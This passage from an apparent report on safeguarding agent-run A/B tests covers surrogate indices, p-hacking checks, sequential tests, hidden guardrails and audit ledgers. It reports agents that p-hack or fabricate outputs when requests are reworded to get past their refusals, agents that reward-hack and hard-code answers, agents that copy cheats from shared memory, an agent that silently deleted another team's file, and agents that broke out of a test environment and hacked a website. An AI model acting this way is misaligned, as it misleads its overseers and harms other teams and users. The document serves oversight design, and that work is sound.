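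That condition can fail because the people who finish first are the ones who joined first. If the effect changes over the weeks of enrolment, their results do not represent everyone's. The method is also less reliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 users with few purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time. No one in a two-week test has reached a six-month outcome. A company could get those outcomes by keeping a random part of the control group off the change after launch, but the correction would come after most users had received the change.

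### Netflix's 200 tests

The largest published check of a surrogate index against real results comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 treatment groups from tests of personalisation algorithms. They used each group's first 14 days to predict its average daily outcome over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the actual result.

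The two methods led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes that would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant gain in the full 63 days of data (precision). Of the changes with a significant 63-day gain, 65% would have launched (recall). No change with a significant 63-day loss would have launched.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that shorter tests are probably worthwhile. A company that finds 65% of its good changes needs about 53% more experiments to find as many as before, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many experiments. This argument is sound for gains, because a later experiment can make up for a missed improvement. But running more experiments does not undo a harmful launch, and it creates more opportunities to launch something harmful.

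About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that called every change inconclusive would have agreed with them 79% of the time. This makes the index's 95% agreement less impressive. The index called about 86.5% of the changes inconclusive, which is 7.5 percentage points more than 79%, so agreement was at most 92.5% and at least one of the published figures is slightly off. If a guardrail blocks only significant losses, an index that finds fewer significant effects could also miss more losses.

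Precision and recall describe how well the index found gains. To measure how well it detects harm, a company would have to count how many of the changes that turned out to exceed a guardrail's margin would have been blocked by the index. This is hard to count from past tests because teams tend to stop the worst tests early.

Finding no harmful launches is encouraging, but the sample was small. The index changed significantly in about 148 treatment groups, and some of those changes may have been losses, so using it would have led to at most that many launches. If none of 148 independent launches does harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 2%, or 20 significantly harmful launches a year out of 1,000. A loss too small to be significant after 63 days would not count as harmful here, and every loss in the running example is that small.

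A two-month outcome also leaves out much of what companies worry about. If an effect takes a month to reach half its final size, its average over 63 days is only about 47% of the final size, so even a perfect prediction of that average would understate the eventual effect by about half. The average also includes the 14 days of the test, which can hide a reversal. If a change raises daily viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowers it by 0.2% for the next seven, the average is (14 × 1 − 49 × 0.2)/63, or +0.07%, even though people watched less for most of the period. Both of Facebook's reversals could have gone unnoticed over 63 days.

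The index's errors averaged out to almost zero across all the tests. But large errors were more common than in a bell curve, and for a company looking for harm, an occasional large error matters more than the average error.

### Learning from past experiments

Most surrogate indices are fitted to records of ordinary use, in which people choose how much to watch, click or buy. Pandora's 21-month advertising experiment shows how unreliable such records can be. Researchers compared its results with estimates made from observational data with methods that follow the same people over time, control for many characteristics or exploit chance variation. Sigerson and colleagues report that these estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. One likely reason is that people who listen more also hear more ads, so more ads go with more listening in the raw data.

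A company with a large archive of experiments can learn from those instead. In each past experiment, the change was assigned at random, so free time and other habits were about equal in the two groups. If experiments that raised first-week visits also tended to raise six-month retention, the link between the two is less likely to come from people's habits. Statisticians call experiments used this way instruments. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a case study Meta published in 2026 uses past experiments as instruments to train a regularised model, which penalises large weights so that it does not fit noise, and then predicts long-term changes in new experiments.

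It is not enough to plot the long-term estimates against the short-term ones and draw a line through them. The noise in the two estimates is related, as it can be between a target and a guardrail, and it can tilt the line the wrong way. Suppose the true short-term and long-term effects have a correlation of −0.3, so that changes which look good early tend to do harm later. Suppose also that the noise in each estimate is as large as the real differences between experiments, and that the noise in the two estimates has a correlation of +0.5. Measured in standard deviations, the slope of the line is

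(−0.3 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = +0.1

The company would conclude that early gains predict later gains, when the opposite is true. Bibaut and colleagues show that adding experiments does not remove this bias if each one stays the same size. They remove it by splitting each experiment's users at random, much like the split-data method for judging launch rules. The short-term estimate comes from one part and the long-term estimate from the other, so the noise in the two is unrelated. In the example, the noise then drops out of the top and bottom of the fraction, and the slope is −0.3.

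Participants at the workshop preferred indices learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary use, but few platforms have enough long experiments. An index with 20 short-term measures needs at least 20 long experiments, and usually many more because most changes have tiny effects. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) relies on statistical regularities across a company's experiments instead of detailed causal assumptions, but its method still requires new tests to resemble old ones.

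*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 196 experiments at the food delivery company DoorDash, each with several metrics. If surrogacy and comparability held in a simple linear form, the level of a metric and the effect of a change on it would follow the same pattern over time. The patterns differed, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about twice in 100,000 cases. For each of about 1,000 metrics, the researchers then compared the pattern in the 50 most similar past results with the pattern in the rest. The two differed significantly for about 77% of the metrics, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

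Their method predicts a new test's effect on day 55 using the past experiments whose daily effects over the first 20 days were closest to the new test's. It works out how early effects related to the day-55 effect in that group, and applies the same relationship to the new test. The company needs to store only each experiment's daily averages, so the calculation takes seconds or minutes instead of hours or days.

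Matching on early results can fail to separate harmful changes from helpful ones. Removing protections against clickbait and making a feed better could both raise impressions by 0.4% in a month, and the method might then match both changes to the same past experiments. Hartog and colleagues suggest that companies also match on other information, such as the type of metric and the target population. Recording how each change is supposed to work would also help catch harm, because a change to quality filters could then be compared with earlier changes to quality filters.

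Sometimes a test does measure the outcome that matters, but too imprecisely to be useful alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the two estimates at Netflix as

*a* × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − *a*) × (effect on the real outcome)

and chooses *a* from past experiments so that launches improve the real outcome as much as possible. The proxy is a more sensitive short-term measure, such as engagement, and the real outcome might be retention. With the settings in Chou's simulations, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 users, and 11% when each has 20,000. This is sensible for finding improvements. As a guardrail it has the same fault as other combined scores, since a gain in engagement can offset a measured fall in retention, and the offset is largest in the smallest tests. A company can keep a separate veto on the real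 outcome and still use the blend to choose among changes that pass.

### Why agents make the past a poorer guide

All these methods assume that a new change resembles those in the past data. This is less likely to be true of agents' changes, because companies use agents partly to find changes that people had not thought of. YouTube's agents write new rewards for the ranking model, so the links between short-term and long-term behaviour in engineers' experiments may not hold in the agents' experiments. The workshop's participants warned that an index learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team testing ranking changes, and that an index can go out of date even for the kind of experiment it came from. People who run a few hundred tests a year may notice when a proposal is unlike anything in the archive. They are less likely to notice when an agent runs a hundred tests a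 week, and each test will still get a confident-looking prediction.

Agents may also learn to change the proxy without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. One participant described a team that finds a link between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60, then sends people a notification every seven days. Suppose that in past experiments, each extra percentage point in the share of users who returned on day 7 went with half a point more on day 60. If the notifications raise day-7 returns by 4 points, the index predicts a gain of 2 points on day 60. But the real gain may be zero, because people are now returning in response to a notification rather than to a better product, as they did in the past experiments. Facebook's year-long experiment suggests that the effect could even be negative, since people who received fewer notifications ended up using the product more.

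This can happen without anyone intending it. An agent that searches for high predicted retention will find the easiest way to raise the prediction, and a weekly notification is much easier to build than a better product. The agents that rewrite the chatbot Ash already choose between versions by how many users return the next day. Spotify's *When Proxy Metrics Break* warns that experiments keep showing positive results while a team damages the link between a proxy and its outcome. In its example, likes go up, the changes ship and the success metrics look healthy every quarter. A correlation in old data would not reveal this damage. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, makes the general point that a correlation doesn't show whether improving the proxy will keep improving the outcome as the optimisation gets stronger.

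Keeping the index out of the agent's target would reduce the agent's incentive to raise it. The agent could optimize other measures, while experimenters use the index, whose formula the agent cannot read, to check for long-term harm. The index could still be wrong about new kinds of changes, even if no one is trying to raise it.

The company therefore has to check predictions against long-term results from a random sample of the agents' own launches, not just the most important or successful ones. In the running example, it could pick 20 launches, keep a different 1% of users off each one for six months, and compare the real effects with the predicted ones. Each comparison would have a standard error of about 0.1%, and the average of all 20 would have a standard error of about 0.022%. The check could reliably detect that the index overestimated effects by 0.06% per launch, but not by 0.02%.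 By the time the six-month results came in, agents launching 20 changes a week would have used the same index to launch about 500 more.

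## Checking for agents that search until a test passes

A 5% error rate applies to one test, planned before anyone has seen the data. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of a change that does nothing, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent can search for a significant result by analysing one experiment in many ways, with different metrics, dates and groups of users, or by building many versions of a change and testing each one. A company can prevent the search within one experiment by fixing the analysis in advance, but this doesn't prevent the search among versions, because every experiment may follow its plan.

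### Searching the analysis

A result is called significant when its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the change had no effect, is below 0.05. Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result is called p-hacking. People usually do it to make a gain appear, but the same kind of search can also be run on a guardrail metric until a loss is no longer significant.

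If a test runs for 14 days and the daily estimates are independent, dropping the worst day raises the overall estimate by about half a standard error. In the running example, with a million users in each group, that is 0.07%, more than three times the loss from one of the agents' launches. A change that truly loses the full margin would then pass its non-inferiority test about 11% of the time instead of 5%. The shift is smaller in practice because the same people come back each day, which makes the daily estimates correlated. Still, nobody would notice it in a report that gave only the final figure.

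Meta's ABTest Agent has made this suggestion to real experimenters. Daley and colleagues built it so that the language model chooses which procedures to run, and in what order, while ordinary code computes every number. In an earlier version, the model wrote its own Python to fetch results. Meta replaced most of that code with command-line tools that accept only fixed arguments, reject dates outside the experiment's lifetime and skip dates the platform has excluded. A report template blocks any report with an empty section, or with a table or figure that does not trace back to one of these tools. Of the agent's 97 skills (instructions for particular jobs), 52 deal with whether a result can be trusted.

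In several sessions the agent still recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. Some experimenters asked for this more or less openly. One asked whether the treatment group was significant in any seven-day period. A four-week test of a change that has no effect has a 19% chance of a significant result in at least one of its four separate weeks, and it contains 22 seven-day periods if they may overlap. Another experimenter named a date that was preventing a significant result and asked for valid reasons to remove it.

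The code guarantees that the estimate for the chosen dates is correct, but this does not help against p-hacking, because every number in a p-hacked report can be correct.

Meta also cannot forbid all exclusions, because some are justified. In one investigation, the same agent took ten minutes to find that a metric was being counted twice on days when experiment versions rotated, so an analyst would have been right to distrust those days.

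Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the fact, and experiments extended after someone has seen the results. Meta allows unlimited searching for debugging, but expects launch decisions to rest on metrics, criteria and a duration fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues do not say how many sessions the audit has flagged, so it is unclear how common the problem is at Meta.

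### Agents given data with no effect in it

The request for "valid reasons" may have worked because of its wording. Daley and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (2026), in which Asher, Malzahn and colleagues found that reframing a request in this way gets past coding agents' refusals to p-hack. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes similar wording, where a user asks for "alternative defensible approaches" and then for the one closest to the published result. Given such prompts, Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, dropped their correct judgement that an analysis could not be completed and invented plausible outputs. Meta's template would probably stop an invented number, but it would not stop an agent from searching until a test passes.

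The best evidence on rates comes from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated randomised trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, follow-up date, sample and exact regression.

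Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. If the 18 outcomes were independent, testing each one once would produce at least one false positive about 60% of the time. The higher rates for GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna therefore suggest that they also searched over samples or regressions. With data from three published studies and a treatment that could not have had any effect, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result 97% of the time.

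When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the code for the chosen analyses on new data with no effect, it gave a significant result only 4.1–5.9% of the time, as it should. The error therefore came entirely from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

These prompts asked for a finding, and an agent told to report one named metric has less room to search. But the design is otherwise close to an A/B test, with random assignment and many outcomes, and the pressure was mild: the prompts even told the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Asking an agent whether it has been searching is not a reliable check either. In another application, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents also corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because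 they chose which tests to correct for after looking at the data.

A company can run a version of this check on its own agent with A/A tests. In 100 such tests, an agent that follows a fixed plan with one metric should report about five significant differences. It would report twelve or more by chance less than 1% of the time.

### Searching the product

Now suppose that every analysis is fixed in advance, and an agent tests 20 versions of a change, none of which affects the guardrail metric. The estimates still differ by chance, and on average the best-looking version appears 1.87 standard errors better than it is. In the running example, a test with 8 million users in each group has a standard error of 0.05%, so the best-looking version appears about 0.09% better than it is. If all 20 versions lower the metric by 0.02%, the best-looking one will seem to raise it by about 0.07%. With a million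 users in each group, the exaggeration is 0.26%. The exaggeration grows slowly as the agent tests more versions. With 100 versions, about a week's experiments for YouTube's agents, it is 2.5 standard errors.

Retrying a pass-or-fail test has a similar effect. If an agent makes 20 slightly different versions, each worse by exactly the allowed margin, the chance that at least one passes its non-inferiority test is again 64%.

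An agent that remembers past guardrail results can combine lucky ones instead of relying on a single lucky test. Suppose it tries 20 small settings changes that have no effect, then combines the ten or so whose guardrail estimates were positive. Each looks about 0.04% better than it is, so together they appear to produce a gain of 0.4% that does not exist. If the company uses a combined score, the agent may then propose adding a change that lowers the guardrail metric by 0.3%, reasoning that the package as a whole is safe. A new test of the package would show the loss.

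This can happen without any intention to deceive. A program that simply picked the best result would make the same error, and people make it too, as in the "Safe" winner's curse that Alcain and colleagues describe. Agents make more attempts than people and retain more of the results. AgentX and YouTube's system both keep records of earlier experiments, and Wang and colleagues can attach about 100 past results to each prompt. These records help agents find improvements, but they also make passing the guardrail part of what the agent searches for, so the guardrail is no longer an independent check.

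### Whether agents break rules knowingly

Some agents go further and get a good score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

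If those rates held on a platform with 10,000 agent-run experiments a year, the best of these models would cheat in 80 of them and the worst in more than 6,000. The choice of model would then matter more than most choices about margins.

In other tests, telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string. Without a warning, they cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for instance by looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when warned. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which a monitor that watched only the web would miss. The UK's AI Security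 Institute tested five models on cyber tasks and caught all five cheating. Most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Agents can also cheat by attacking systems outside the test. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the incident alongside Gray Swan's results.

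It is uncertain how much of this carries over to product experiments. In a hacking task, an agent can steal an answer that somebody has already written down, but the outcome of an A/B test is what millions of people do next. To improve a metric without improving the product, an agent has to tamper with the measurement by changing the metric's definition, the logging code or the assignment of users. It has far fewer ways to do this when a separate platform controls those parts.

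Some of the tests come closer to the harms that guardrail metrics are meant to catch. In one Gray Swan scenario, described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This closely resembles a product change that meets one team's target but worsens another team's guardrail metric.

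*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code in a loop much like those at YouTube and Kuaishou. The agent had an hour or 30 experiments to lower an error score on Quran recitation data. Codex averaged an error of 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but Codex's three programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hard-coded values, most of them apparently memorised answers, while Claude Code's contained none. Anyone comparing only the scores would therefore have picked the wrong agent. Three runs each is a very small sample, though, and both agents ran on models that their makers have since replaced.

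*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) argues in its headline that small cheats predict serious ones. This is plausible, but none of these tests followed the same agents into a live experiment on users, so the rates are more useful for choosing between models than for forecasting what an experimentation agent will do.

Shared memory deserves particular caution because agents can copy cheats they find in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Among agents told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated when the record of their teammates' work was empty, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected gave little protection, as most agents still copied it. Cheating also carried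 over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not.

Agents that read an experiment journal may therefore learn the trick from a manipulated result, even if the entry is marked "rejected". It is safer to move the entry somewhere only people can read it and restart the agents that have already seen it. Vaid's results suggest that this would bring cheating back down to its starting level of a third.

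### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

Before a test starts, the margin, the metrics, the users to include, the dates and the rule that turns the results into a decision should all be locked so that the agent can't change them. Software should then run the plan.

People tend to leave out the decision rule, which sets how an estimate leads to a verdict. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on a well-known question about immigration and social policy. A prompt that pushed for confirmation hardly moved Claude Code's estimates but did reverse its verdicts, often where no one had fixed a decision rule. Codex behaved differently. A company that fixed every metric but let the agent write the conclusion would be exposed to the same problem.

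Someone also has to decide which analyses are acceptable, because even honest choices can change the results a great deal. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock-market data. On a question about trends in trading volume, the middle half of the answers spanned almost 11 percentage points a year, and whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation. Written reviews by other AI agents left the disagreement almost unchanged, so having a second agent review the analysis afterwards is a poor substitute for a plan. Gao and Xiao's solution splits the work among four agents. The first lists the possible analyses, and the second removes the invalid ones and sets the statistical method before any estimate exists. The third runs the remaining analyses, and the fourth checks the work. They built this for auditing published papers, but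 an experimentation platform could separate the roles in the same way.

Real faults will still appear during an experiment, like the double counting at Meta. Whoever decides to exclude a day should see the evidence of the fault but not how the exclusion changes the result. The exclusion also has to apply to both groups.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction for cases where nobody fixed a plan. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis again. Let *u* be the reported p-value, *a*₁ the share of reruns that pick the analysis when the subsample gives a p-value of *u* or less, and *a*₀ the share that pick it otherwise. The corrected p-value is

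*ua*₁/(*ua*₁ + (1 − *u*)*a*₀)

If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both cases, the p-value stays at *u*. In the open-ended simulations, agents picked the original analysis again in about 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the rest. At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.51. The correction reduced false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns for each analysis. It also reduces power. With 240 reruns, it detected a real effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance. The method cannot account for a person who keeps rewording the prompt. A company that can run another experiment would probably use it mainly for audits.

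### Looking at results more than once

An agent that checks a test every few hours and can stop it as soon as the result is favourable has many chances to get a false positive. The risk grows with each check, though more slowly than it would with independent tests, because successive checks share most of their data.

| Equally spaced looks | False positives if each look uses 1.96 standard errors | Threshold at every look that keeps the total at 5% |
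|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

The thresholds in the last column work only if the company fixes the number of looks in advance. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Koomen and colleagues, 2022), which Daley and colleagues cite on this problem, develops tests that stay valid however often anyone looks. One version computes

Λ = √(*s*²/(*s*² + τ²)) · exp(*x*²τ²/(2*s*²(*s*² + τ²)))

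at each look. Here *x* is the estimate so far, *s* is its current standard error, and τ is the typical size of effect that the company expects, set before the test. Λ measures how much better the data fit effects of about that size than no effect at all. The result is significant once Λ reaches 20.

This works because, if the change has no effect, Λ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. Its expected value stays at 1 throughout the test. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20, so Λ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For a non-inferiority test, the company replaces *x* with *x* + *m*, the distance from the margin, and passes the change only if Λ reaches 20 while the estimate is on the safe side of the margin.

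This kind of test is less sensitive than one with a single planned look. With a million users in each group and τ at 0.4%, a loss has to reach 0.43% to be significant, compared with 0.28% for a single look. For small effects, the test needs up to about 1.9 times as many users. Large losses reach significance early, so the method suits an automatic shut-off well.

A sequential test corrects only for repeated looks at one comparison. If an agent tries twenty versions of a change, each with its own valid sequential test, there is still up to a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Being allowed to stop early also makes it more tempting to end a test before a slow effect has had time to appear.

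### Confirming on fresh users

Repeating a test after the launch decision corrects the running total of losses, but repeating it before the decision can also stop a version that passed by chance from launching. If the company retests each version that passes, a version that loses exactly the margin has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of passing both tests. Over 20 such versions, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 64% to about 5%. The extra testing is modest, since only the versions that passed need a second test.

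The second test needs a new random split. If chance put more heavy users in the treatment group, those people will still be heavy users next week, so running the winner on the same two groups would repeat much of the advantage that chance gave it. The company can reuse people from earlier tests if it randomly assigns them again and the earlier versions have no lasting effect on their behavior.

The agent also gets only one attempt at confirmation. If it can revise a version that failed and resubmit it, the confirmation becomes another test to search on, and the 5% starts to rise again. Someone therefore has to count the attempts, including those under new names, which requires a complete record of what the agents have run.

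Confirmation does not stop losses well within the margin, such as the 0.02% loss in the running example, so the company still has to add up these losses across launches.

### Hiding the guardrail from the agent

If agents do damage by choosing candidates based on guardrail results, a company can withhold those results from them. The agent optimises its target and nominates one candidate, then a separate system checks that candidate against guardrails the agent has never seen.

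Reporting only pass or fail is a weaker safeguard. It stops the agent from choosing the version with the best guardrail result, but not from resubmitting until one passes. With three submissions, a change that worsens the guardrail metric by the full margin has a 14% chance of passing at least once.

Hiding results also makes agents worse at their work. At YouTube, Wang and colleagues gave agents different amounts of history while they tuned a model's training algorithm. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, agents with the full record scored −0.84, those that saw only the five best past results scored −0.72, and those with no history scored 1.05, the worst of the seven set-ups. The experiment did not test hiding guardrail results alone, so the size of that effect is unknown. It would do some harm, because agents can use guardrail results to fix a harmful idea, as AgentX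 did when it flagged small declines and redesigned its ranking boost.

A company can avoid much of this loss by hiding some guardrails from the agent, or by showing it results from only half the users and basing the decision on the other half. Splitting the users ensures that the hidden check covers the same harms as the visible one. A separate hidden metric may instead catch an agent that has found a loophole in the visible metrics.

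Either way, the agent must be unable to get at whatever is hidden from it. In trial runs without isolation, Gao and Xiao's agents found other agents' outputs and copied them. The agent that writes rewards at YouTube can already query user logs. An agent with that kind of access could calculate most guardrails for itself even if the prompt leaves them out, so whether they are hidden depends on its database permissions.

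## Deciding who may launch, stop and audit

Someone at the company has to set the agents' database permissions, choose the margins, approve launches and decide when launching should stop. If the team that wants the launches makes all these decisions, it can widen the margin until a harmful launch passes, however good the test is.

An oversight procedure assigns these decisions in advance. Companies already practise some of the steps below, while others are only proposals.

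| Step | Failure it answers | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate owners for guardrails | Teams loosen the limits that block them | Disputes, and some good changes blocked | Partly practised at Airbnb |
| Software limits on what agents change | Agents alter the measurement or other teams' code | Some useful work becomes impossible | Practised at Kuaishou and Meta |
| Risk tiers | Reviewers give every change the same few minutes | Someone must maintain the tiers | Proposed; AgentX sorts only by measured loss |
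| A record of every trial | Failed attempts vanish, so a lucky pass looks like a first try | Extra software and storage | Tested on model training, not on users |
| Staged rollout | A severe fault reaches everyone at once | Hours to weeks of delay | Practised at Kuaishou |
| Rehearsed rollback | The company cannot undo a launch quickly | Old versions must keep working | Tested on AWS's demonstration shop |
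| A yearly loss budget | Many small losses each pass | Launching sometimes stops | Proposed |

### Who owns the guardrails

A guardrail's owner should be someone whose goals do not depend on the target metric. The owner defines the guardrail metric, sets its margin and can block a launch. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the company's sycophantic update but had no power to block its launch. Airbnb comes closer to this arrangement because the affected teams help decide whether a change that failed a check should go ahead.

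The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to have compliance officers who are independent of operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without its approval. A company could protect its guardrail owners in the same way.

Guardrail owners are biased too, because someone who is blamed for harm but gets no credit for improvements will choose margins that are too tight. The company can counter this by judging owners on both how many planted harms get past their guardrails and how many harmless changes those guardrails block.

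Ownership works only if agents cannot change what the owner controls, including metric definitions, margins, logging code, the assignment of users and the holdout list. Software should enforce these limits because a prompt is not enough, as Meta's experience shows. Its agent loads written instructions as it needs them, and Daley and colleagues point out that if it never loads an instruction, it doesn't follow it and no error appears. When they connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where no report template constrained it, its answers became noticeably less accurate. Narrow tools rule out some useful analyses, so Meta kept a more flexible route for specialised work.

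### Which changes need a person

A company can save its reviewers' time for the changes where a person is most likely to notice something that the metrics miss.

| Tier | Examples | Before the live test | Before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Page layout, faster code | Automatic checks | Software launches it if every guardrail passes; people check a random sample |
| Medium | Ranking weights, notifications, prices | Automatic checks | A guardrail owner approves it after a confirmation test |
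| High | Ranking rewards, safety filters, features for children | A person approves it | The owner and a specialist approve it, with long-term follow-up |

A change's risk tier should depend on which files and settings it touches. If the tier depended on the expected size of the effect, small changes would all count as low risk even when their effects accumulate, and an agent could get a large change through by splitting it up. Software can assign the tier from the files and settings without relying on the agent's description.

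High-tier tests don't each need a meeting beforehand. For example, a person could approve a range once for each of the four reward settings that YouTube's agents tuned on live users, and the agents could then run many tests within those ranges.

### Whether approval stays meaningful

Suppose agents run 100 tests a week, as at YouTube, and 8% lead to a launch. If a person spends half an hour on each test, review takes 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. Spending two hours on each of the eight launches takes 16 hours. A platform with 100,000 experiments a year would need about 28 full-time reviewers to spend half an hour on each.

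A large company could manage that, but reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms. With 20 independent guardrails, noise alone would flag about 40 of every 100 harmless changes. If software first discards the changes that did not improve their target, reviewers see about three flagged changes a week instead of 40.

Spending longer on the results does little to help a reviewer spot small losses, because in the running example's typical test, a change that loses 0.02% looks almost the same as a harmless one. The reviewer can contribute more by asking how the change works, whom it might hurt, and how many versions the agent tried first. Sigerson and colleagues report that launch decisions already depend partly on costs and benefits that the main metrics do not capture.

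The company can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding bad proposals to their queue and making sure these can't launch even if approved. One a month is too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers caught 9 of 12 in a year, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate would run from about 43% to 95%. With one a week, catching 39 of 52 would narrow it to about 61% to 86%. If reviewers catch few of these proposals, the company should send them fewer changes to review or stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

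### A record of every trial

A reviewer can find out how many versions an agent tried only if the failed ones were recorded. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, built and tested a system that records them. Its agents improve machine-learning programs, so the trials are training runs and involve no users. The six tasks range from a simple classifier to a small language model.

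A language model proposes one change at a time, and a worker program applies it. Separate control software, which the agent cannot influence, handles each trial as follows:

1. It checks that the edit touches only permitted files, and rejects the edit if not.
2. It writes a marker file and lets the training run start.
3. It reads the score and keeps the change only if the score beats the best so far.
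4. It adds one entry to a ledger, whatever the outcome, and deletes the marker.

If a run crashes, the marker stays and blocks the next series of trials until the failed run is recorded in the ledger. The ledger is append-only, meaning the control software adds entries but never changes or removes them. Each entry holds the proposal and its rationale, references to the edit and the log, any score, the decision, the type of failure and a fingerprint of the starting files.

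Of 1,445 trials, the software kept 236 changes and discarded 662 that ran properly but brought no improvement. The other 547 failed, for example because the program crashed. A record of only the kept changes would have left out five-sixths of the trials.

Wong also ran 50 trials with a loop that logged only valid runs, and 43 left no entry. In one task all 30 trials failed, so the ledger was empty, as if nobody had run anything. Wong designed this loop to omit failures and chose one task in which everything failed, so the figure of 43 does not estimate how many trials ordinary teams fail to record. The governed system's record is also complete by design, so the trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

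The fingerprints exposed a real fault, which is better evidence that the ledger is useful. Some series of trials had not started from the same files, so their results could not be compared, and Wong reran all 15 series in that experiment. But the rerun scripts, which worked outside the control software, deleted the faulty ledgers. So a company has to enforce the append-only rule in the storage system itself, where neither agents nor engineers can get around it.

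There is less evidence that the limit on edits works. None of the 547 failures in the main trials was an attempt to edit a forbidden file, though the check did block such an edit in one deliberate test.

Wong calculates six measures from the ledger. The last column suggests uses in product experiments, which the study did not test.

| Measure | Definition | Possible use for A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
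| Acceptance rate | Share of trials kept | A sudden rise may mean an agent has found a loophole |
| Invalid rate | Share of trials that could not be evaluated | Shows how many tests faulty code or assignment wasted |
| Repeated-bad rate | Share of proposals that repeat a rejected idea without a new reason | Exposes agents that resubmit until something passes |
| Provenance completeness | Share of trials with identifiers for the proposal, edit, run, score and decision | Lets an auditor trace a launch back to its test |
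| Artifact-reference coverage | Whether entries point to the edit and log, or classify a failure that came before the run | Shows whether an auditor can find the underlying evidence |
| Failure taxonomy | Number of failures of each type | Separates crashes from configuration errors |

Showing agents a record of earlier trials does not reliably stop them from repeating failures, so software has to count the resubmissions. In a small test on the simple classifier, 70% of proposals repeated a rejected idea when the model had no record, 70% when it had a summary, and 80% when the summary included reasons.

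A ledger for A/B tests would also need to record each guardrail's margin, the estimated effect on it and the number of users, even for metrics that could not block the launch. The company could then add up small losses across launches. No one knows whether such a ledger helps people find errors faster. Wong proposes testing this by planting errors and comparing reviewers who have the ledger with reviewers who do not.

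### Launching in stages and going back

A staged rollout limits how many people a severe fault can affect. In the running example, a broken checkout that takes an hour to detect affects up to one million people if the change has reached 1% of users, and up to 100 million if everyone has it. A company could hold a change at 1% of users for a day to catch crashes and then at 10% for two weeks to catch moderate losses, but no practical schedule would reveal a loss of 0.02%.

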